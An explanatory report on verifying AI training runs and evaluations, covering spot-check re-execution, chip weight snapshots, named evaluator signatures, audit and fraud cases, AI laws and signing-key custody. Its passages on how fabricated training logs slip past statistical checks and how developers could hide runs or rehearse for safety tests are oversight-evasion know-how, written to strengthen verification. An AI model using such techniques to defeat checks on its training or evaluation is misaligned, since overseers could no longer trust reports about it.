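*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, based on random spot checks, for scientists who want colleagues to verify a trained model. The scientist can experiment freely at first. Before the run to be verified, she posts a "blueprint" containing the dataset, model design, settings and procedure. After each epoch, she publishes a single hash, a Merkle root, covering all the weights she saved in that epoch.

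To check a submitted training run, a verifying scientist first trains a separate model under the same blueprint to learn what normal training looks like. The scientist then uses a statistical test to compare measurements from each step of the submitted run with those from the separate run, and re-runs ten random 50-step segments of the submitted run.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three small models: a simple classifier of particle-physics data, an image classifier and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. They used 2,700 training runs, including control experiments. Some runs were honest, and some involved one of three kinds of cheating. The cheats reversed the sign of part of each update, corrupted the training data, or skipped the end of the run and filled in the log with copied material.

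In the main experiment, the system rejected every run with reversed updates or corrupted data. Its results for fabricated runs were close to the odds in the table:

| Share of the run that was fabricated | Fabricated runs that passed | Most that should pass, in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% to 47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2% to 4% | 3% |
| 50% | none | 0.1% |

The verifier would need to check 29 segments instead of ten to catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth fabricated. The system rejected no honest runs of the physics classifier or the autoencoder, but it rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier.

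Nearly all of the system's ability to detect forgery came from re-execution. The statistical judge can detect reversed updates because the reversed entries partly cancel the others. If a share *s* of the entries in an update changes sign, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2*s* and the judge's main measurement by (1 − 2*s*)², so reversing 30% of the entries leaves only 16% of the normal signal. But genuine measurements copied with a little added noise look normal. No statistical detector in the study did much better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones. For the image classifier, the spot check alone performed slightly better than the full system.

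Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again, which is hard to justify where re-execution is possible. Most of that time went to the verifier's own full run, while re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier does need to do some training to set the tolerance, but perhaps not a complete run.

The image classifier also shows that a loose tolerance can let large errors pass. Its results varied so much between repeats that some verifiers would accept a segment with an error as large as 84% of the distance the weights had moved. In one case, the verifier drew a segment in which the cheat had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps. The error was 58%, below that verifier's limit of 65%, so the run passed.

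Nguyen and colleagues point out other gaps. They did not build the public ledger or test the protocol against forgers who design their logs to survive re-execution. As described, the protocol does not require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last segment to end at the submitted model, so a scientist could log one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the hashes at these points would prevent this.

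### Checking the training of large models

All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. SciCheck's largest model had about 500,000 parameters. Choi and colleagues tried their memory test on a billion-parameter model, but their simulated attacks used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The 2021 and 2023 results therefore show that the methods can work in principle, but not how well re-execution would work for a model trained across thousands of chips.

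The cost of spot checks might be acceptable. If a training run cost $100 million and the verifier re-ran 300 of its 10,000 segments, the re-runs would cost about $3 million in computing. The verifier would also need hardware similar to the developer's, and the developer would have to keep thousands of saved copies of the weights, each of which may take up terabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer with unusual hardware could re-run the chosen segment for the verifier, saving the weights more often. The verifier could then pick a smaller piece of that segment, and they could repeat the process until the piece was small enough for the verifier to check.

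Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier needs the developer's data, weights and code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its records, and later load the real files onto the cluster for checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rival countries. A domestic regulator might find it easier, but the public would see only a statement that 300 segments had matched, and would have to trust whoever ran the cluster.

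Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory remove that need for trust, since the developer would prove each training step without revealing the data or weights. Xu and colleagues leave such proofs out of their ledger to avoid the extra machinery, but say they could be added later to prove claims about the value of data. Choi and colleagues say cryptographic proofs of training are too slow to be practical.

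The amount of computation explains why. The 500 summaries in the Cambridge safety test came to about 19,000 tokens, and the small GPT-2 run covered about 460,000 times as many. Training also takes roughly three times as much computation per token as producing an answer. Even a perfect proof would show only that the stated data and starting weights lead to the final model, so it would not reveal another run that the developer hadn't disclosed.

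### Chips that record snapshots of the weights

Re-execution tests only the training runs that a developer reports. Outsiders need evidence from the chips to find unreported runs, such as private rehearsals for a safety test. Shavit proposes that chips in data centres should record this evidence automatically.

In his design, the chip's built-in software pauses work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip either keeps a hash of the copy or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made.

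An inspector later collects the hashes, and the developer has to produce a training log that leads to each one. If the developer hid the run, it has no log it can safely show. It could try to forge one, but this is a harder version of the earlier problem because the forger has the real log and plenty of computing power. Shavit treats that problem as unsolved. He suggests, among other defences, having the chip record a hash of the settings and data at the start of training, before the developer can know which weights a snapshot will capture.

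Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10²⁵ calculations on the H100 chips in Shavit's example. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of holding one from the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence of the secret run. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, 771 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one chip with evidence of the run.

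The inspectors' count is accurate only if their list of chips is complete. Shavit proposes that governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, but he acknowledges that hundreds of thousands had already been sold, many without the necessary security features. Chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and he knows of no simple way to distinguish this from training on the chip itself. Some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could try to train on those.

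Shavit accepts that a developer with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage an inspector could see. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 makes this less certain, because its inventors extracted keys without opening the processor. The danger is greatest in the version of Shavit's plan in which an ordinary processor does the recording for an AI chip that lacks the security features.

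Scher and Thiergart discuss a later variant that puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They warned that the vast majority of the methods in their survey needed years of research before use. The few exceptions with a strong record in other fields included staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

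## Named people as signers

A named person's signature on an evaluation report, like staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, relies on someone who knows what happened and has to answer for what they say.

Suppose an evaluator signs a report stating that a model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A chip can confirm which test ran, but she can judge how relevant the test's questions were to making viruses. If her statement is false, an employer, a court or a professional body can punish her, which should make her more careful than an anonymous evaluator. She can also refuse to sign if the evidence is weak, which would warn everyone waiting for the report.

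Accountants, psychologists and courts have produced evidence on parts of this argument, mostly outside AI. The evidence is less favorable than the argument would lead readers to expect, particularly on whether signing makes people more careful.

### Naming the audit partner

Company auditing provides the best evidence on whether naming a person on a report improves the work. An engagement partner leads each audit, but in some countries readers used to see only the firm's name. When those countries began to require the partner's name, researchers could compare audits from before and after.

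British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change, using companies in the United States and other European countries as controls. They found that audit quality generally rose, and so did fees.

The American rule took longer and ended up weaker. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, suggested requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would affect how partners behaved. The large audit firms replied that partners already had plenty to lose, and that a greater risk of lawsuits would make audits more expensive. The final rule, in the PCAOB's *Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2015), was a compromise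 in which the partner still signs with the firm's name, and the firm reports the partner's name on a separate form within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a public filing.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues studied the rule's first year in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They compared companies whose audit reports came out between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier, using samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. Li had also worked on the British study.

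Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the researchers used nine indirect measures. One was discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain. Unusually large ones can be a sign of manipulated accounts that a careful auditor would have challenged.

Discretionary accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts both fell from the previous year, which looked good for the rule. But auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls seemed to be wrong more often. The economy could have caused any of these changes.

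The researchers therefore looked for companies to which the new form made little difference. Some large companies already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put a recording or transcript online, and the researchers found 167 that had done so in 2016. If, for example, the average score for suspicious accruals fell from 10 to 8 at companies newly naming the partner, and from 10 to 8.5 at companies that already did so, only the extra 0.5 could be attributed to the rule.

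On this kind of test, eight of the nine measures showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies became quicker to reflect bad news in their earnings, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that already named their partners, but did not rise significantly compared with companies whose reports came out just before the rule took effect, or with British companies.

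A study with too little data can also miss a real effect, so the confidence interval matters more than the label "insignificant". For discretionary accruals, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.019 to 0.014, where a negative number means better audits. The British estimate was −0.041, which is outside that interval. If the American form had worked as well as the British signature seemed to, this study would probably have detected it.

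Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, did find a significant increase in audit quality in the American rule's first year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that study relied on comparisons over time, without a control group. Cunningham and colleagues also saw some improvements in their own data until they added a control group, so their result deserves more weight.

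The difference between signing and appearing on a form may not explain why the British and American results differ. Dutch partners also have to sign, and a 2014 study by Blay and co-workers found no substantial change in audit quality in the Netherlands. American partners were already under more pressure than British ones, from PCAOB inspections and from class-action lawsuits, which Britain did not allow. The British rule also arrived during a financial crisis, which makes the choice of control companies especially important.

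The British result has some independent support. Liu (2017), using French, German and Dutch companies as controls, found that after the British rule more analysts followed British companies and analysts' forecasts became more accurate. Liu attributes part of the improvement to better audits.

A published name can also help readers by letting them look up the signer's earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had to correct its accounts. Real investors seem less interested. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early research found no significant market reaction when the forms naming audit partners appeared. A hospital choosing between two AI models might care more than a shareholder does, but it would need years of reports under the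 same evaluator's name before her record was useful.

Personal risk can also make signers too cautious. Carcello and Santore (2015) built a mathematical model in which named audit partners gather more evidence and report more conservatively than is best. An evaluator facing similar risk might repeat tests unnecessarily, or qualify her report so heavily that it no longer helped anyone decide whether to use the AI model.

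### Does signing make people more honest?

The idea that signing changes behaviour seemed to gain strong support in 2012. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In two laboratory experiments, participants solved puzzles and were paid according to the scores they reported on a mock tax form, but the researchers secretly knew their real scores. In a third study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom.

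Governments around the world worked to apply the finding. The five researchers then joined two others to test it again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants. The last repeated the first laboratory experiment, with an analysis plan registered in advance.

The table shows the difference in cheating between people who signed first and people who signed last, in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). Negative numbers mean that those who signed first cheated less.

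| Study | Participants | Effect of signing first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, first laboratory experiment | 101 | −1.05 |
| 2012, second laboratory experiment | 60 | −0.53 |
| 2012, insurance customers | 13,488 | −0.20 |
| 2020, dice | 444 | 0.11 |
| 2020, word puzzles (four studies) | 408 to 2,522 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 2020, repeat of the first experiment | 1,235 | −0.04 |

The paper gives an interval of −0.07 to 0.15 for the last figure, which is centred on 0.04, so one of the signs is probably a misprint. The sign makes no practical difference, because an effect of 0.04 in either direction is close to zero.

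Kristal and colleagues suggested that the original laboratory results might have come from chance in small samples, or from poor supervision. Chance does not explain the first experiment very well. Each of its three groups had about 34 people, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about √(1/34 + 1/34), or 0.24 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.48 about one time in twenty, and a gap of 1.05 far more rarely.

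In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods, published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance study's data. The customers' mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with about as many people driving 500 miles as 5,000 or 40,000. There were 1,339 cars between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none above. People often round large numbers when they write them by hand, and the customers' earlier readings contained many round numbers, but the readings from the experiment did not.

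Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars (6,744) were in a different font from the other half. The readings in one font looked like copies of those in the other, with a random number of up to 1,000 added. Data Colada could not tell from the file who had done this. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). Data Colada's later post *Clusterfake* alleged tampering in the first laboratory experiment as well.

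This episode is decent evidence that people can judge what a machine would not measure. A hash of the insurance file would have matched, and no signature check looks for missing round numbers or an odd font. But five researchers had put their names to the original paper, and its false data stood for nine years. Anonymous critics were able to find the problem because the file had been posted online with the 2020 paper. Anyone who wants an evaluator's judgement should make sure that she, and preferably some strangers, can see the transcripts.

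The disputed claim was about where on the form people sign, so the retraction doesn't show that signatures are useless. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about signing compared with not signing. They mention two experiments that found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but that is too little evidence to settle the question.

Research on honesty oaths is more directly relevant. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. Experts and laypeople both failed to predict which oaths would work best. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a smaller average effect, 0.13 standard deviations,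 and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

The wording of a declaration therefore seems to matter, and people can't reliably guess which wording will work. The participants were also playing for small sums, with no employer who wanted a favourable answer. Asking an evaluator to declare that her report is honest takes almost no effort and might help a little, but her declaration would be a poor reason to believe the report.

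### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows how badly human vouching can fail when the evidence comes from a computer. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches, reported cash shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them based on Horizon's records.

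Several groups of people vouched for those records, and they differed greatly in what they could have known. The sub-postmasters had to confirm their branch accounts at the end of each trading period. They could count the cash in the till but could not look inside the software. If they refused to confirm a figure they thought was wrong, they could not carry on trading normally. If they confirmed it to keep the branch open, the Post Office could prosecute them for false accounting. Their signatures were therefore very weak evidence that the figures were right, because they could neither check the figures properly nor realistically refuse to sign.

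Post Office managers and investigators could have asked Fujitsu about known faults. In its 2021 judgment in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office knew of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and failed to disclose them. An individual investigator who appeared in court on the Post Office's behalf may not have known of them.

Fujitsu's engineers were the best placed to know about bugs in the Post Office's accounting software. In a 2019 judgment, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton*, a barrister advised the Post Office in 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions knew of bugs and had not disclosed them. The engineer later told the public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of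 an expert witness.

Readers of AI evaluations face the same difficulty. The people who know a test harness best usually work for the company that built the model, and an outsider who signs without access to it resembles the sub-postmaster more than the engineer. A tamper-evident log of remote changes would have helped the sub-postmasters if someone outside Fujitsu and the Post Office could have read it, but it would not have revealed a bug that produced a wrong total.

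The threat of punishment did not work well either. Sub-postmasters went to prison or lost their businesses many years before the people who had vouched for Horizon faced questions. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the magazine first reported the problems in 2009, and the Post Office later spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters proving that Horizon was at fault.

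The Post Office's general counsel from 2015 to 2019 declined to give oral evidence to the inquiry. She lives in Australia, and the inquiry's chair said he had no adequate means of compelling her to attend. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to cooperate with the inquiry in 2024, not for anything she said about Horizon. The tribunal has so far certified only that there is a case to answer. A police investigation into the wider scandal continues.

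An evaluator in one country who signs a report for a developer in another could be just as hard to reach. Her signature is more useful if a professional body can remove her right to practise, since that doesn't require bringing her to court.

### The rule on computer evidence

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party that wanted to rely on a computer's records to prove that the machine was working properly and that nobody had misused it. The party could do this with a certificate signed by somebody in a responsible position at the organisation that ran the computer.

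Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that this presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform. The presumption is also hard to rebut, because a defendant would need evidence of faults that only the computer's owner or supplier is likely to have.

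In January 2025 the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change the rule, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). One difficulty is deciding which records a new rule should cover. The Ministry's accompanying announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, suggests treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. The Ministry also warns that trials could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

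The same announcement attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and accepts that no change to the presumption would stop people misleading a court. Requiring the old certificate would probably not have been enough to save the sub-postmasters, because a Post Office manager who believed that Horizon worked could have signed one in good faith. A duty to hand over error logs and lists of known bugs would have given the defence evidence to use.

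Reform has been slow. On 9 September 2026 the government's page still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence, published by the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. Any decision now falls to a different government. Meanwhile, Solicitors Journal reports that a fault in the courts' own computer system caused evidence to go missing, or appear to, and that staff covered it up.

If a prosecutor in England submitted an AI company's evaluation log as evidence today, the court would start by presuming that the computer that made it was working properly. The defendant would have to find any fault in the evaluation harness.

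### Who has to sign or answer now

Very few AI laws require a named person to sign anything. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Under Article 47, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and keep the declaration for ten years. Annex V requires the declaration to include the signer's name and function, and on whose behalf they signed.

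The signer bears less personal responsibility than the signature suggests, because the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration, and the Act's fines fall on the provider. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so the signer may be an employee vouching for colleagues' work. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month, so companies do not have to sign these declarations yet.

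The Act requires no such declaration for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documents that include evaluation results. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and document attempts to make them misbehave. A developer that gives the European Commission false or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Again, the company is responsible for the results, and no individual has to sign them.

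California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. The rule applies whether or not anyone signed the statement, so it covers an unsigned web page as well as a sealed report.

California's rule has two weaknesses. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the state may have to show what people at the company knew or should have known. The penalty is also too small to frighten a large developer, though it would frighten an individual evaluator. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue.

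California's governor signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One provides for standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. A group of experts was due to recommend in November whether the state should place evaluators inside the leading companies and whether it should define an adequate audit. The second question is more urgent, because it is hard to hold evaluators to a professional standard that doesn't exist yet.

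Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Jefferson Public Radio mentions a federal bill, the Frontier Act, that would require testing, but Congress has not passed it. According to the Associated Press, the White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

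### Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays

The power to refuse to sign is of little use to an evaluator if refusing would put her out of business. Outside evaluators usually work under contract to the companies whose models they test, and they depend on those companies for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because "we want them to let us back in".

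A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Writing it would cost her $400,000 on average. If she softens the report, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost her $2 million in penalties and lost clients, or $200,000 on average. Softening it therefore leaves her $200,000 better off on average, even though she faces a heavy personal punishment if she is caught.

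Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. A developer could likewise hire five evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. Early registration would help here, as it would with the five test runs. If each evaluator publicly registered her contract before starting work, readers could ask what had happened to the other four reports.

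Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In the example, a harsh report would no longer reduce the evaluator's income, so she would take a risk by softening it and gain nothing. But someone other than the developers would have to choose the evaluators. The developers would also still control access to their models, and an evaluator without access cannot test anything, even if her salary is guaranteed.

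In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling on companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The signers also want evaluators to keep full editorial control over their reports and disclose their conflicts of interest. Admitting several groups would make it harder for one to hide a bad result, because the others might publish it. Disclosure is the weakest of these measures, since a reader who learns that the developer paid for a report still has to guess how much the money influenced it.

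Company auditors face much the same conflict, because the companies they audit pay them. But the PCAOB inspects their work and can penalise individual partners, and the firms have many other clients. AI evaluators have only a handful of large developers to work for, and most of the rules that might discipline them have not been written yet. The evidence from audit partners may therefore make named AI evaluators look more dependable than they are. Naming evaluators could also do more good than naming audit partners did in the United States, because evaluators have so little other oversight.

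Compulsory audits would give evaluators steadier work and make it harder for developers to avoid being audited. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can also prevent tests that companies run only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Both could be right, depending on how much the law leaves to the company. If the law requires only "an audit", companies are likely to choose the cheapest one available, but a requirement for access to transcripts and a public report would be harder to meet with an empty exercise.

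One person may also lack the knowledge to sign for everything. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues write in their guidelines for policymakers that a proper evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and should cover the incentives inside the company as well as the model. A cybersecurity specialist who signed the whole report would be guessing about the mental-health section. She could sign her own section and name the colleague responsible for the other.

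Siegel-Singh also suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. The insurance data support this more directly than any other reply to the conflict of interest, since strangers with access to the file found what the signers had missed. Some transcripts of dangerous-capability tests would be unsafe to publish, but an evaluator could still show them to a rival under a confidentiality agreement. Knowing that a rival would read the same transcripts would give the evaluator a good reason to read them properly.

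## Custody of the signing keys

A valid signature on an evaluation report shows only that somebody used the evaluator's private key. Even if she has read every transcript, someone else with access to the key could sign a report she has never seen. The signature's value as evidence of her judgement therefore depends on who else could have used the key.

A person can control a signature in three ways: by holding the key, triggering its use, or choosing what it signs. Suppose a build server automatically signs reports each night with an engineer's key. The IT staff who run the server hold the key and could copy it. Any colleague who can edit the scheduled job can trigger a signature. Anyone who can change the results file can choose what the server signs. The engineer named on the certificate may be unable to do any of these things.

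Anyone who copies the signing key can sign anything at any time. Protecting the key does not stop a colleague from changing a score in the results file before the file is signed.

### Ways to control a key

Most security measures limit one or two of these powers and leave the rest alone.

| Method | Holding the key | Triggering its use | Choosing what it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Prevents copying | Little effect | No effect |
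| Two-person approval | No effect | Nobody can sign alone | Helps if both people check the file |
| Threshold signature | Nobody has the whole key | Several people must take part | Helps if they check the file separately |
| Short-lived key tied to a login | Leaves almost nothing to steal | Anyone who controls the login can sign | No effect |
| Rotation | A stolen key is useful for less time | No effect | No effect |
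| Revocation | A stolen key becomes useless once readers hear of it | Same | No effect |

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and computes signatures internally. A computer sends it the hash of a report and receives a signature, but the key never leaves the device unencrypted. An intruder who takes over the computer can therefore sign forged reports only while the break-in lasts. If the key were in an ordinary file, the intruder could copy it and go on forging reports for years. The device does not check whether a report is true, so it will also sign the hash of a false one.

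Under two-person approval, the signing system signs only after two authorised people agree. This stops a dishonest employee from signing alone, but the second person also needs to know what she is approving. A hacked computer could show her the report with the figure 0.319 and send the hash of a version with 0.819 for signing. To detect this, she should use a separate computer to compute the hash of the report she reviewed and compare it with the hash awaiting signature. She is unlikely to do this if she has to approve forty requests in a morning.

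A threshold signature builds a similar rule into the mathematics. Suppose the private key is 11, and any three of five people should be able to sign. The key's owner picks a formula that equals 11 when *x* is 0, such as 11 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each person a share, which is the formula's value at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The shares are 14, 19, 26, 35 and 46. The first three people can recover the key, because 3 × 14 − 3 × 19 + 26 = 11, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two people cannot recover it, because for every possible key, some formula of this kind fits their two shares.

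The three people can also sign without ever putting the key together. Suppose a signature is the key times the hash, so a hash of 13 should give 143. Each person multiplies her own share by 13, which gives 182, 247 and 338. Combining these as before gives 3 × 182 − 3 × 247 + 338, which is also 143. Anyone could divide 143 by 13 to find the key, so real schemes add secret random numbers. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify one such scheme in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. If one person creates the key before dividing it, she could keep a copy, and the protection would depend on her honesty.

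A group can instead give each member an ordinary key and tell readers to require three signatures out of five. Readers can then see who signed, which a single threshold signature does not show.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, uses keys that exist too briefly to be worth stealing. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process. The signer's computer creates a new key pair in memory. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking the account to the public key. The computer signs the file and puts the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, which records the time. A reader checks that the signature was logged while the certificate was valid.

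With Sigstore, someone who steals an evaluator's password, or breaks into the company that runs her login, could sign in her name. A Google account would therefore be an awkward choice for signing a report on a Google model. Readers should reject any certificate that is not in a public log, as with Certificate Transparency, but Sigstore leaves users to check the log for misuse of their own identities. An evaluator could do this fairly easily, since she knows how many reports she has signed.

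Replacing a key at regular intervals, called rotation, limits the damage from an unnoticed theft, provided that readers also stop accepting new signatures from the old key. Revocation, an announcement that readers should no longer trust a key, works only after somebody has noticed the theft.

### Three keys out of five

Suppose five people each have a key, and a valid report needs three of their signatures. In any year, a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so the chance of the thief getting exactly three is

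10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%

Adding the chances of getting four or five keys brings the total to about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. With a single key, the chance would be 1 in 20. Likewise, if each person has an independent 5% chance of accidentally losing their key, there is a 0.12% chance that fewer than three keys remain and the group can no longer sign.

The calculation fails if all five keys are in one company's network. If the 5% risk comes entirely from a break-in that exposes the whole network, the thief gets either all the keys or none, so the chance of a forged report is 5%, the same as with one key. Even a small shared risk makes forgery much more likely. If there is a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes every key, and separate risks bring each key's total to 5%, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1.1%, roughly nine times the figure for independent keys.

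The rest of Sigstore's system depends on its root keys, which five people hold on separate hardware tokens. By default, three of the five must sign. *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, 2021) explains that the organisers chose keyholders from different companies, industries and regions. That removes the danger of a shared office network, but five people who use the same model of token would still share any flaw in it.

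Even if the keys are independent, the 0.12% figure covers only theft. If the developer sends all five people the same falsified results, they may all sign willingly.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouched for the public keys of websites, people and government services. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue certificates in the names of Google, Skype, the CIA and others. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the attack for the security company Fox-IT and identified 531 forged certificates, but could not rule out more (*Black Tulip*, 2012).

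DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module that required a smartcard and a PIN to activate each key. Some keys were permanently active because DigiNotar's servers used them to sign regular lists of revoked certificates. Anyone who controlled those servers could also have the module sign forged certificates, so the intruder did not need to extract the keys.

The eight servers that managed the company's certificate authorities all belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under common administration. The intruder gained administrator rights over it. Within 37 hours, five of the eight servers had opened the page that the intruder used to move files, and the investigators concluded that all eight were compromised. A three-of-five rule would have helped little if the five keys had been on those servers.

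The intruder first broke into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. The company noticed on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared its certificates with its office records. DigiNotar revoked the forgeries it knew about and believed it had contained the attack, but it missed at least one certificate for Google's sites. An attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user reported a warning from his browser, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the first forgery. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

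The investigators could not say exactly what the intruder had signed. DigiNotar kept its certificate logs on the compromised servers, and the intruder had tampered with records there. Switching off the security module deleted its own short log. Nobody could find the serial numbers needed to revoke 198 of the 531 known forgeries individually. On 1 September DigiNotar therefore changed its online checking service to accept only certificates on a list of known genuine ones.

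Even certificates dated before the break-in became unreliable, because the intruder may have been able to make new ones with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues made one exception, for certificates used in shop payments. The intruder had also compromised the server for those certificates, but according to DigiNotar the smartcard for its key had been in a vault throughout. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

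### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. Its targets included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, reports that the group had a private key Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to sign login tokens. A mail server uses these tokens to identify who is logged in.

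The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft should also have retired the key in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand, and stopped changing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

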